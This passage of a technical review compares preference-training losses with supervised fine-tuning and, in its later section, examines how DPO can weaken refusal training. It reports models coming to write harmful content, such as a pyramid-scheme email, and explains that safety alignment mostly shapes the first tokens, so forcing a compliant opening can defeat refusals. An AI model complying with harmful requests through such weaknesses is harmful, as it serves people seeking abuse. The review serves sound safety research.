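SimPO avoids the extra length by averaging over tokens. Without this averaging, the model tended to write longer, poorer text. Ethayarajh and colleagues tried KTO without a reference model, starting from the Zephyr SFT model. This version scored 47.5 on GSM8K, compared with 53.5 for ordinary KTO and 40.0 for DPO, but it needed careful tuning of the weight on desirable responses.

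A reference also helps the model retain what it already knows. SimPO has no reference, but its developers report that the policy stays close to its starting point if the learning rate is small and the preference data cover many subjects. Those conditions don't always prevent forgetting. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO lowered the GSM8K score from 74.8 to 71.3 and the score on Winogrande, a test of common sense, from 77.3 to 72.5, while DPO lowered them only to 73.5 and 76.4. But on Mistral 7B after SFT, SimPO preserved the mathematics score while DPO lowered it by three points, so losses with a reference can also cause forgetting.

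Removing the reference stops the loss from tying the policy to a base model that can't answer, but training still starts from that model. The SimPO runs described here all began after SFT.

### Separating the starting point from the reference

In DPO, the SFT model normally provides both the initial parameters for training and the reference probabilities that the loss uses to measure change. The experiments that skip SFT use the base model for both, so they can't show which substitution causes the failure.

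The form of the loss suggests that the model's starting point matters more than the reference for rambling and missing end tokens. For each pair, the reference contributes a single fixed number, its log odds of the chosen response against the rejected one. That number affects how strongly DPO trains on the pair, but it carries no information about turn markers, the end token or any response outside the data. Using an SFT model as the reference therefore can't make a base model hold a conversation. Similarly, a base-model reference wouldn't make an SFT model go back to continuing documents, because the loss doesn't include the reference's probabilities for such text.

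The formula for the optimal policy, in which the reference shapes the probability of every response, assumes that the reward of every response is known. But with a finite set of preference pairs, the policy mostly keeps its old behavior on other text because training started from that behavior and didn't move far.

In the experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues, and in the test of KTO without a reference, training started from an SFT model and only the reference changed. The closest to a base-model reference is in the last row of the table above, where the reference was the SFT model without the prompt. That model had been trained to produce answers but wasn't shown the question. The trained model scored 2.6 points below ordinary DPO, and its answers were only slightly longer. The poor reference did limited harm there, but the degenerate Tulu 2 runs show that a badly matched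 one can ruin training.

There is less evidence on the effect of the starting point alone. CPO doesn't use a reference model, so Saeidi and colleagues' CPO runs with and without SFT differed only in the starting point and the SFT data. The base model still learned to converse, but CPO's loss includes a supervised term that makes up for much of the missing SFT.

None of these teams ran DPO on an SFT model with the base model as reference, or on a base model with the SFT model as reference. Both runs would require little extra work, since an ordinary pipeline already produces the checkpoints they need. If the starting point matters rather than the reference, the base model should still ramble after DPO, even with the SFT model as reference.

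## Losses that add a supervised term or limit the fall

Changing the reference policy doesn't stop DPO from making chosen responses less likely, because the loss still depends only on the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one. Several newer losses also respond to the probability of the chosen response itself. Some add a supervised term that raises this probability, and others penalize a drop in it. Researchers have also proposed two of these losses, ORPO and KTO, as ways to skip a separate SFT stage. But most tests start from a model that has already been through SFT, so there is much more evidence about limiting the drop than about skipping SFT.

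### Adding the SFT loss to DPO

The simplest remedy is to add the SFT loss on the chosen response to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\sigma(m_\theta)-\frac{\lambda}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\Big]$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the supervised term, and dividing by the length $|y_w|$ turns the sum over tokens into an average. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) used a loss of this form to train models on reasoning problems. Regularized preference optimization (RPO), from the same year, also adds a supervised term, as a guard against overrating responses that the preference data barely cover. CPO does the same without a reference policy. If $q_w$ and $q_l$ are the policy's probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, its loss is

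$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{q_w}{q_l}\right)-\log q_w\right]$$

To see what the supervised term does to DPO, write $w=\beta\,\sigma(-m_\theta)$ for the weight that DPO gives a pair and $s=\lambda/|y_w|$ for the weight of the supervised term. A small training step then changes the chosen response's log probability by approximately

$$\eta\big[(w+s)\,\lVert g_w\rVert^2-w\,g_w\cdot g_l\big]$$

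The chosen response becomes less likely only if the overlap $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $(1+s/w)\lVert g_w\rVert^2$. Under DPO alone, it only has to exceed $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$.

Take again a chosen response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5 under the base model. With beta at 0.1 and $\lambda$ at 1, the weights develop as follows:

| Margin | DPO weight $w$ | Supervised weight $s$ | Overlap needed for a fall, as a multiple of $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ |
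|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.0047 | 0.005 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.0007 | 0.005 | 8.5 |

At the start, the supervised term adds only a tenth to the upward push on the chosen tokens, so it does little to prevent an early fall in their probabilities. Its influence grows because DPO's weight shrinks as the margin grows, while the supervised weight stays the same. At a margin of 3, DPO alone would nearly stop training on this pair, but the supervised term keeps raising the chosen tokens' probabilities, and its push fades only as they approach one.

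Without the division by length, the supervised weight would be 1, or 20 times DPO's initial weight, and training would amount to SFT with a small preference correction. CPO's loss, as written above, does not divide by length. Developers who use one of these losses should check whether their training code sums or averages the supervised term.

### Penalties for falling below the reference

DPOP, the loss from Pal and colleagues' Smaug project, leaves DPO unchanged until the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference policy:

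$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(m_\theta-\lambda\max\{0,\,-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\}\big)\Big]$$

For example, if the chosen response's log probability falls by 2 and the rejected one's by 10, DPO's margin with beta at 0.1 is 0.8 and the factor $\sigma(-m_\theta)$ is 0.31. With $\lambda$ at 5, the penalty lowers the margin to −0.2, raises the factor to 0.55, and makes the push on the chosen response six times as strong as the push on the rejected one.

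Cal-DPO gives each response its own target. In the form that Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, present, it adds two squared terms to a DPO loss without beta:

$$\frac{1}{\beta^2}\Big[\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\tfrac12\big)^2+\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)+\tfrac12\big)^2\Big]$$

The targets for the implicit rewards are therefore one half and minus one half. With beta at 0.1, the chosen response's log probability should rise by 5 and the rejected one's should fall by 5.

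Both losses are defined relative to the reference policy, so they are better at preserving what an SFT model can already do than at training a base model to do something new. If a base model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.003, DPOP's penalty disappears once the policy matches that probability. Cal-DPO's target, a log-probability increase of 5, would make each token of a 200-token response only 2.5% more likely. Raising each token's probability from 0.5 to 0.8 takes a total increase of 94, which would require a beta of about 0.005.

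### KTO's reference point

KTO has no supervised term, and it scores each response separately. Its loss compares the response's log ratio with a reference point $z_0$:

$$u=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-z_0\right],\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,[1-\sigma(u)] & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,[1-\sigma(-u)] & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

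The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are both 1 by default. The reference point is the KL divergence between the model and the reference model, which measures how far the model has moved overall. Computing it exactly would require sampling from the model at every step. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead match each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, average the log ratios, and replace a negative average with zero.

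Because KTO scores each response on its own, it can keep raising a chosen response's probability after the rejected one's has collapsed. If the chosen response's log probability has fallen by 10 and the rejected one's by 60, DPO's margin at a beta of 0.1 is 5 and its gradient factor $\sigma(-m_\theta)$ is 0.007. The corresponding factor in KTO's gradient, $\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)$, is 0.20 for the chosen response if $z_0$ is zero. But KTO's factor approaches zero at both extremes of $u$, so KTO has little effect on a chosen response whose log probability has fallen by 100.

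The moving reference point may also explain why KTO works better on base models. As a base model learns to write like an assistant, even answers to the wrong prompt should become more likely, which raises $z_0$. If a chosen response's log ratio reached 94, the factor would be about 0.0001 if $z_0$ were zero but 0.16 if $z_0$ were 80. KTO could therefore keep training on a response long after DPO had stopped.

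This fits the advice from Ethayarajh and colleagues that developers can set the reference point $z_0$ to zero if SFT has already covered the desirable responses, but must estimate it if KTO starts without SFT. In their test, removing the reference point lowered the GSM8K score from 53.5 to 49.5 and the BIG-Bench Hard score from 52.6 to 49.0. That test started from an SFT model, so it doesn't show how much the reference point matters for a base model.

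### Weakening the push on the rejected response

*DPO-Shift* multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a number $f$ slightly below one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO-Shift}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-f\,\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Under DPO, lowering the log probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. If the rejected response's term is multiplied by $f = 0.95$ and beta is 0.1, lowering both log probabilities by 100 reduces the difference inside the sigmoid by 0.5, so the loss goes up.

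The chosen response's log probability now changes in proportion to $\lVert g_w\rVert^2-f\,g_w\cdot g_l$. A smaller $f$ therefore helps whenever the two gradients overlap, as they did for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs under a Llama-3-8B SFT model. The drawback is that the margin grows more slowly, as it did for 81.7% of the pairs. Raising $f$ above one has the opposite effect, and a run at $f=1.05$ soon produced unreadable text.

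The results show that a higher chosen likelihood may not improve a model's responses. At $f=0.95$, Llama-3-8B had a perplexity of 4.5 on chosen test responses, compared with 19.0 after DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical token probability, so that probability was about 0.22 instead of 0.05. However, the MT-Bench score at this setting was slightly lower, at 6.44 compared with 6.51 for DPO.

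Other values of $f$ did better, and the highest score was 6.74, at $f = 0.9$. But the experiment tested 16 settings, including some that changed $f$ during training, and a few would probably have beaten DPO by chance. Seven beat it on Llama-3-8B and only three on Qwen2-7B. DPO-Shift won more consistently in a direct comparison with DPO, but there the judge was told to consider how close each answer was to a reference answer from the dataset, which favors a loss that keeps the model close to the chosen responses.

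### Replacing the KL divergence

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace part of the problem to the KL divergence in the RLHF objective. An f-divergence is a more general measure of the difference between two distributions:

$$D_f\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[f(t)\big],\qquad t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

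The KL divergence is the $f$-divergence with $f(t)=t\log t$. Repeating the DPO derivation with another suitable $f$ gives the same loss, except that the implicit reward is $\beta f'(t)$. Earlier work required $f$ to be convex, but Pipano and colleagues proved that this isn't necessary. If $f'(t)$ has a limit as $t$ approaches zero, the derivation works exactly when that limit is minus infinity.

They then showed that the same loss also follows from a much weaker objective, which penalizes changes only to the responses in the preference data, so probability can move to unseen responses without penalty. If some unseen response has a reward at least as high as the recorded ones, the best policy lowers every recorded response to at most $c$ times its reference probability, where $c$ minimizes $f$. For the KL divergence, $c$ is $1/e$, or about 0.37, so even the chosen response loses at least 63%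 of its probability.

To avoid this result, $f$ must have its minimum at one or above. This condition has not been proved sufficient, and it concerns the best policy, not what happens during training.

SquaredPO uses $f(t)=(\log t)^2/2$, which is smallest at $t=1$. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SquaredPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\sigma\left(\beta\,\frac{\log t_w}{t_w}-\beta\,\frac{\log t_l}{t_l}\right)\right]$$

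where $t_w$ and $t_l$ are the ratios for the chosen and rejected responses. If the chosen response drops to a tenth of its reference probability, its implicit reward is −23β, compared with −2.3β under DPO. Further falls therefore become very expensive.

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those of the model before this training. These are the win rates:

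| Epochs | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO still lowered the probability of chosen responses, but less than DPO did. Of the chosen responses whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.6% kept falling in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

SquaredPO thus prevented the damage from training too long but hardly improved the model. Stopping DPO after one epoch would have worked about as well. The two methods also scored almost the same on AlpacaEval 2 after one epoch, at 29.2% for SquaredPO and 29.6% for DPO. The team used standard DPO settings and didn't tune them for SquaredPO, so SquaredPO's best results may be somewhat higher.

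The formula looks unsuitable for a base model. The expression $(\log t)/t$ peaks at $t=e$ and then declines, so the loss discourages any chosen response from becoming more than about 2.7 times as likely as under the reference. That limit may be high enough for an instruction-tuned model, but training a base model may require making a long answer many orders of magnitude more likely, which the loss would discourage.

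### Head-to-head tests after SFT

A direct comparison gives little support to the idea that preventing displacement improves answers. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested several losses on Llama-3-8B after SFT on UltraChat. The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, and GPT-4.1 judged the answers on AlpacaEval 2. The team evaluated models released by SimPO's developers for DPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO.

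| Training | Win rate, corrected for length | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 3.73% | 10.19% |
| DPO | 9.37% | 16.77% |
| DPO plus a supervised term | 4.25% | 8.45% |
| DPOP | 4.53% | 4.04% |
| Cal-DPO | 4.56% | 7.45% |
| CPO | 4.25% | 9.69% |
| KTO | 4.27% | 3.98% |
| ORPO | 5.43% | 7.08% |
| MixDPO | 14.42% | 36.65% |

DPO plus a supervised term, DPOP and Cal-DPO all scored about half as well as ordinary DPO on the corrected measure. Filtering out pairs with high CHES scores reached 8.13% at best. Pang and colleagues don't list the penalty weights they used, and too high a weight could explain the low scores. The loss would then mostly imitate the chosen UltraFeedback responses, and SFT on those responses alone scored 0.27%.

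MixDPO, the team's own method, sorts preference pairs by the difference between their quality ratings and trains with DPO on those with a clear difference. It then uses SFT only on the chosen responses in the 7,387 pairs whose ratings differ by less than 0.5. The reasoning is that a chosen response can still be a good example even if the two responses are too close in quality for the comparison to be useful.

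MixDPO's advantage is large but fragile. Raising the threshold to 1 reduced its corrected win rate to 6.48%, and raising it to 1.5, which sent about half the pairs to SFT, reduced it to 3.80%. Swapping the closest tenth of the pairs with the next-closest tenth reduced the score to 8.72%, slightly below DPO's. On Arena-Hard, MixDPO won 16.6% of comparisons, compared with 20.4% for DPO. Pang and colleagues say the SFT phase counteracts overly long answers, but the gap between MixDPO's raw and corrected win rates suggests its answers were still long.

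A supervised signal may do more to preserve existing skills, but it is not always necessary. On Mistral 7B, DPO lowered the GSM8K score from 38.5 to 30.5 and CPO lowered it to 35.5, while MixDPO left it at 38.5. KTO scored 39.0 without a supervised term, and on Llama-3-8B, DPO raised the score from 47.5 to 52.5.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen et al.) introduces ComPO, another approach to pairs that DPO handles badly. ComPO makes well over a thousand small random changes to the weights in the model's output layer and checks whether each one makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. It then combines the results into one update, or skips the update if too few changes passed. DPO has no such check, so its steps can make the chosen response less likely.

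The team ran DPO on pairs with clearly different log probabilities, then ran ComPO on 100 of the remaining pairs. Compared with DPO on all the pairs, this raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 9.71% to 11.66% for Mistral 7B after SFT, from 4.14% to 5.39% for Llama-3-8B after SFT, and from 32.59% to 35.79% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The main exception was Mistral-7B-Instruct, whose Arena-Hard score fell from 14.4% to 10.5%.

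ComPO's updates are very small. In one test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the chosen response became 3% more likely and the rejected one 10% less likely. Such changes can't undo a large fall in likelihood from earlier DPO training, so the higher win rates probably have another cause. Applied after DPO, ComPO raised the score of a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Base, from 15.28% to 16.20%, but it is unclear from the paper whether that model had SFT first.

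### One training stage or two

ORPO goes furthest in replacing SFT, because it trains a base model on examples and preferences at once. Let $p_w$ and $p_l$ be the chosen and rejected responses' probabilities per token, averaged geometrically. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_w-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w}-\log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right)\right]$$

The term $-\log p_w$ is the ordinary SFT loss, averaged over tokens. The rest compares the odds of the two responses.

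A base model trained with ORPO learns to answer mainly from the SFT term, because the preference term depends only on the odds ratio between the chosen and rejected answers. Chosen and rejected probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 give an odds ratio of 1.5, and so do 0.1 and 0.069. The preference loss is therefore the same in both cases, while the SFT loss is 0.69 in the first and 2.30 in the second. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the separate SFT term may be redundant because the preference term already contains $-\log p_w$. This is right for ASFT, a related loss whose preference term is $-\log p_w-\log(1-p_l)$, but in ORPO another part of the preference term largely cancels $-\log p_w$ when both probabilities are small.

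Gorbatovski and colleagues tested whether one stage is enough by training Llama 3.1 8B with ORPO and ASFT, both directly and after a separate epoch of SFT. Both stages used UltraFeedback, so the SFT stage added no new text, unlike in the Zephyr comparison. The direct runs lasted one or two epochs to keep the amount of training similar. Their learning rates were 6 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, about ten times those used after SFT, and the team tuned each method. Neither extra data nor an unsuitably low learning rate can therefore explain any difference between the two setups.

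Both losses worked better after a separate SFT stage. The best approach removed the SFT term from the loss, ran SFT first, and added a coefficient like DPO's beta to the preference term. After tuning, none of the methods in the study clearly outperformed DPO. With only 5–10% of the SFT data, most methods reached at least 95% of the score they got with all of it.

ORPO's supervised term also brings little benefit to a model that has already had SFT. In a test by Ethayarajh and colleagues, ORPO lowered the GSM8K score of Zephyr's SFT model from 39.0 to 36.5, while DPO and KTO raised it. But ORPO raised the BIG-Bench Hard score from 46.3 to 47.5.

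The case for skipping SFT is strongest for KTO, which did about as well without SFT as with it on the larger Llama models. Gorbatovski and colleagues didn't include KTO in their comparison, so it isn't known whether KTO without SFT would still match a two-stage version tuned with equal care.

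## What happens to refusals and values

Most tests of newer losses measured chat quality or mathematics. In those tasks, when training lowers the probability of a chosen response, another good answer may become more likely. In safety training, the alternative to a refusal is often the harmful answer, so DPO can make a model less safe even when every preference pair favors the safer response.

### Refusal training that produced fewer refusals

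Razin and colleagues ran DPO on two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, solely to make them refuse harmful requests. They used 435 of the 450 prompts in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests, and kept 15% of those for testing. Each model generated two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals always ranked above compliant answers. If both answers refused or both complied, the ranking model PairRM ranked them.

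Both models already refused most of these requests, so more than 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. For example, one prompt asked for an email that would draw retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama declined twice in almost the same words, each time offering other help, but it wrote the email after one epoch of DPO.

Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on the test prompts were similar. The "No" and "Never" problem occurs here with whole sentences. Lowering the probability of one refusal also lowers the probability of the other, and compliant answers gain some of the lost probability.

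Razin and colleagues trained aggressively, using the highest learning rate that still lowered the loss after one epoch. That rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶, is ten times the one in the Zephyr experiment, and a lower rate might have done less damage. But the run took only about 12 updates, and a developer who checked only the loss would have seen it improve and noticed nothing wrong.

Missing SFT can't be the cause, because the developers had already put both models through SFT and other training. That earlier training contributed to the problem, since a model that usually refuses will usually produce two refusals when asked for a pair of responses.

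### Three ways to keep the refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried three remedies. The table shows how much the average log probability of the chosen responses changed in each case.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO plus a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
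| DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the supervised term |

The test of the supervised term was fair, because the team picked the weight that gave the most refusals in training. The human-labelled pairs were answers from various other models to the same prompts, always with a refusal chosen and a compliant answer rejected. The run on these pairs also used a learning rate five times lower, which may explain part of its success.

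The filter used a length-corrected version of the CHES similarity score and left only about 18 pairs, so the model also received much less training. The reduced training could explain why refusals didn't become rarer, but not why they became more common. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked equally well, while keeping more made refusal rates fall again.

Pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers tended to have high CHES scores, so the filter removed mostly those pairs. Training on either kind of pair alone lowered the refusal rate. A developer could therefore first try a simpler filter that uses the judge's labels to keep only pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer.

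With the filtered pairs, the chosen responses became less likely even as the model refused more often. Other refusals probably became more likely instead, which would make this displacement benign. A drop in the likelihood of the chosen response is therefore a poor warning sign by itself, and developers also need to sample answers and count the refusals.

Refusals from another source can cause the opposite problem. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) first used human-written refusals as chosen responses and the SFT model's own answers as rejected ones. The human refusals were improbable under the SFT model, and DPO on these pairs made the model refuse too often and forget other skills. Neither happened when a system prompt was used to make the SFT model write the refusals itself. A base model would be much less able to write such refusals because it hasn't learned to follow a system prompt.

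### Where refusals come from

In most published comparisons, a model learns to refuse mainly during SFT. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, found that base models almost never refuse, while their instruction-tuned versions reliably do.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured the training stages of OLMo 3 7B separately. One branch of this open model answers directly ("Instruct") and the other reasons first ("Think"). The table shows the share of final answers that a judge model classified as unsafe on two benchmarks. The final models had been through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

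| OLMo 3 7B | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

SFT accounts for nearly all of the improvement. DPO then raised the unsafe rate in both branches. Reinforcement learning lowered it on SORRY-Bench, but neither final model was as safe as the Instruct model had been after SFT. Each stage used different data, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the loss functions from those of the data.

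The base model's 39% also needs careful interpretation. If a base model almost never refuses, many of its "safe" answers are probably irrelevant or useless. A model that writes better but refuses as rarely could be more dangerous.

OLMo 3 also has versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% for a version trained to follow instructions to 55.7% for one trained on general tasks. The effect of skipping SFT on safety therefore depends heavily on the data used in the next stage.

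Much larger models show a similar pattern. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and SFT. The two versions scored about the same on tests of unsafe answers, needless refusals, moral dilemmas and cheating on programming tasks. The researchers warn that this may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

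Later preference training can weaken refusals even when its data have little to do with safety. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), DPO on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, lowered an SFT model's refusal rate on harmful requests by 9.1 percentage points. The rate fell by 6.8 points in a matched model that had been trained on safety text near the end of pretraining.

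DPO can still improve a model's judgment about when to refuse. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports that SFT taught a model to write fluent refusals in Hausa. DPO then reduced refusals of harmless requests to 11%, while the model still refused every harmful request in the test. But DPO did not reward the model for writing good Hausa.

### How the two stages change a model's stances

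*Value Drifts* studies the same question for opinions. The researchers asked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, at many points in training. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with 92%.

SFT changed the models' stances quickly, and the direction depended on the data. After SFT on WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, the probability that Llama-3-3B gave a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. After SFT on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, the probability of a neutral answer barely changed, but the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. The datasets leaned the same way, with 72% of WildChat's examples on the tested topics being neutral and 67% of Alpaca's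 being supportive.

DPO on UltraFeedback moved the stances much less, by at most 0.13 on abortion, immigration and climate change. The researchers describe the effect of preference training in general as minimal. This is too strong, because on climate change PPO raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.20 and SimPO by 0.27, both more than SFT on Alpaca did for immigration.

DPO had a small effect largely because the two responses in an ordinary preference pair usually differ in style or length but take much the same position. In a test of this explanation, a large Qwen model wrote one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When the supporting answers were the chosen ones, DPO raised Llama-3-3B's probability of supporting immigration by 0.53. SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO left it unchanged.

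When the opposing answers were the chosen ones, DPO moved the model only partway toward them. The researchers attribute this to the influence of the reference policy. DPO rewards only a change in the odds, so the final odds depend heavily on the starting odds. If training multiplies the odds of the chosen stance by 100, a model that began with even odds ends up taking that stance 99% of the time, while a model that began at 1 to 100 only reaches even odds, although the margin is the same in both cases.

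All of these preference runs began after SFT, so they don't show what DPO would do to a base model's stances. Ordinary preference pairs contain so little disagreement about values that the model would probably keep most of the mixture of opinions it picked up in pretraining.

### A failure that fell only after DPO

Not every desirable behavior comes from SFT. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) tested whether models give practical help to people in distress or merely comfort them. One scenario involves a frightened person with type 1 diabetes and no insurance. A good answer acknowledges the fear and explains where to get affordable insulin. An answer fails if removing the comforting sentences leaves little of use.

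OLMo-2 7B failed in 34 of the 65 scenarios that combined distress with a practical constraint (52.3%), both as a base model and after SFT. After DPO, it failed in 9 (13.8%).

The base and SFT models failed at the same rate, but perhaps in different ways. A base model can drift off the subject, while an SFT model can offer only sympathy. The scores for the OLMo-2 stages also came from two AI judges that, in the main study, agreed only moderately with independent human raters on this kind of failure. Still, a drop from 34 failures to 9 is too large to dismiss as noise.

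The base model also often offered solutions when someone only wanted sympathy, but here most of the improvement came with SFT. Ariel and Laban suggest that learning to follow instructions fixes this problem, whereas getting past mere reassurance takes preference training. As with OLMo 3, the stages used different data, so SFT with better examples might have done that too.

### Why safety training changes mostly the first tokens

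Earlier work by Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A model that begins with "Sorry, I cannot" will normally keep refusing, but one forced to begin with a compliant phrase may comply. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation that covers both SFT and DPO.

They assume that once an answer is under way, the base model can already predict the rest of it almost perfectly. For any small $\epsilon$, there must be a position $t_c$ after which

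$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1}\mid x,\,y_{\le t})>1-\epsilon$$

This must hold for refusals and harmful answers alike. When one token has nearly all the probability, the softmax responds very little to a small change in the logits. If $C$ is an upper limit on how strongly the parameters affect the logits, then at every position after $t_c$

$$\big\lVert\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{\le t})\big\rVert<C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

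The gradients of the SFT and DPO losses are both sums of such terms, one for each token, so the later tokens contribute little. Each update then leaves the later tokens nearly as predictable as before, so the same argument applies to the next update. The proof also requires a learning rate low enough to limit the total change over the run, and it assumes that training changes the first tokens.

The measurements support a weaker version of the assumption. Lyu and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B using 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the next token rose steeply after the first few positions but settled at around 0.5, well below the near-certainty required for the proof.

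The gradient of a token's log probability with respect to its own logit is one minus its probability. Five opening tokens with a probability of 0.05 therefore contribute 4.75 in total, while 95 later tokens with a probability of 0.5 contribute 47.5 because there are so many more of them. The opening tokens may still dominate, for a reason the proof doesn't include. Refusals tend to begin alike, so the gradients of the opening tokens add up across examples, while those of the later tokens partly cancel.

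The DPO loss in this analysis uses the base model as both starting point and reference, as happens when a developer skips SFT. If the argument is right, SFT and DPO on a base model both produce refusals that depend on the first few tokens, so neither skipping SFT nor adding ordinary SFT would fix this weakness.

### Safety training on a base model

The early-token analysis also suggests that refusing may be one of the easier things for DPO to teach a base model. Suppose each of a refusal's first five tokens has a probability of 0.01, and the base model can complete the refusal from there. Raising all five probabilities to 0.8 takes a log ratio of 22, or an implicit reward of 2.2 with beta at 0.1. If the rejected response's probability doesn't change, the pair's weight is still 0.10 at that point, which is large enough for training to get that far. Teaching the whole 200-token answer in the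 earlier example took an implicit reward of 9.4, and the weight is close to zero well before that point.

But the model can rank every pair correctly well before it starts to refuse. At a margin of one, the probability of each of the five tokens in this example has risen only to about 0.07, so the model will almost never produce all five. If much of the margin comes from lowering the probability of the rejected response, the five probabilities will have risen even less.

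*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three failed attempts to use DPO to stop a small Brazilian Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests. The model had been through general SFT but not yet SFT on safety examples. In one attempt, it ranked nearly all the training pairs correctly, but its answers didn't change. The report attributes the failure to the model's strong tendency to comply and the small dataset.

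A base model would also have trouble producing its own safety pairs. If it refuses 2% of the time, only about 4% of its pairs will contain exactly one refusal. The developer would have to take refusals from elsewhere, and these could be as improbable under the base model as the human-written refusals in the *Index SLM* experiment were under an SFT model.

Even so, DPO without SFT can make a model safer, as Karouzos and colleagues found with OLMo-3-7B. The model's writing may get worse, though. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) trained a small add-on to a language model to make its answers safer. SFT alone kept the text fluent but improved safety only a little, DPO alone improved safety but made the text worse, and the two together produced safe and fluent answers.

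In *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, Pant (2025) ran a small direct comparison using Anthropic's dialogue data and OPT-350M, a base model from Meta. A reward model scored 50 answers for harmlessness and 50 for helpfulness.

| Training of OPT-350M | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 22% |
| SFT | 48% | 56% |
| DPO | 36% | 46% |
| SFT, then DPO | 44% | 66% |

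DPO slightly lowered the harmlessness score with or without SFT, but the differences amount to two or three answers, so they could easily be due to chance. The gains in helpfulness are more convincing. SFT also ran for two epochs and updated the whole model, while DPO ran for one epoch and trained only small added matrices.

A proper test would train a current base model and its SFT version on the same safety preference pairs, using each model as its own reference. Karouzos and colleagues came close to this, but they scored responses with a moderation model that can't distinguish refusals from harmless rambling. The test should count refusals of harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests and unusable answers separately. It should also include an SFT version whose training examples contain no refusals. If that version learned to refuse and the base model didn't, the general ability to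 answer prompts would be the deciding factor. If neither learned to refuse, safety training would need examples of refusals before preference pairs could help.

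## How much SFT training pipelines still need

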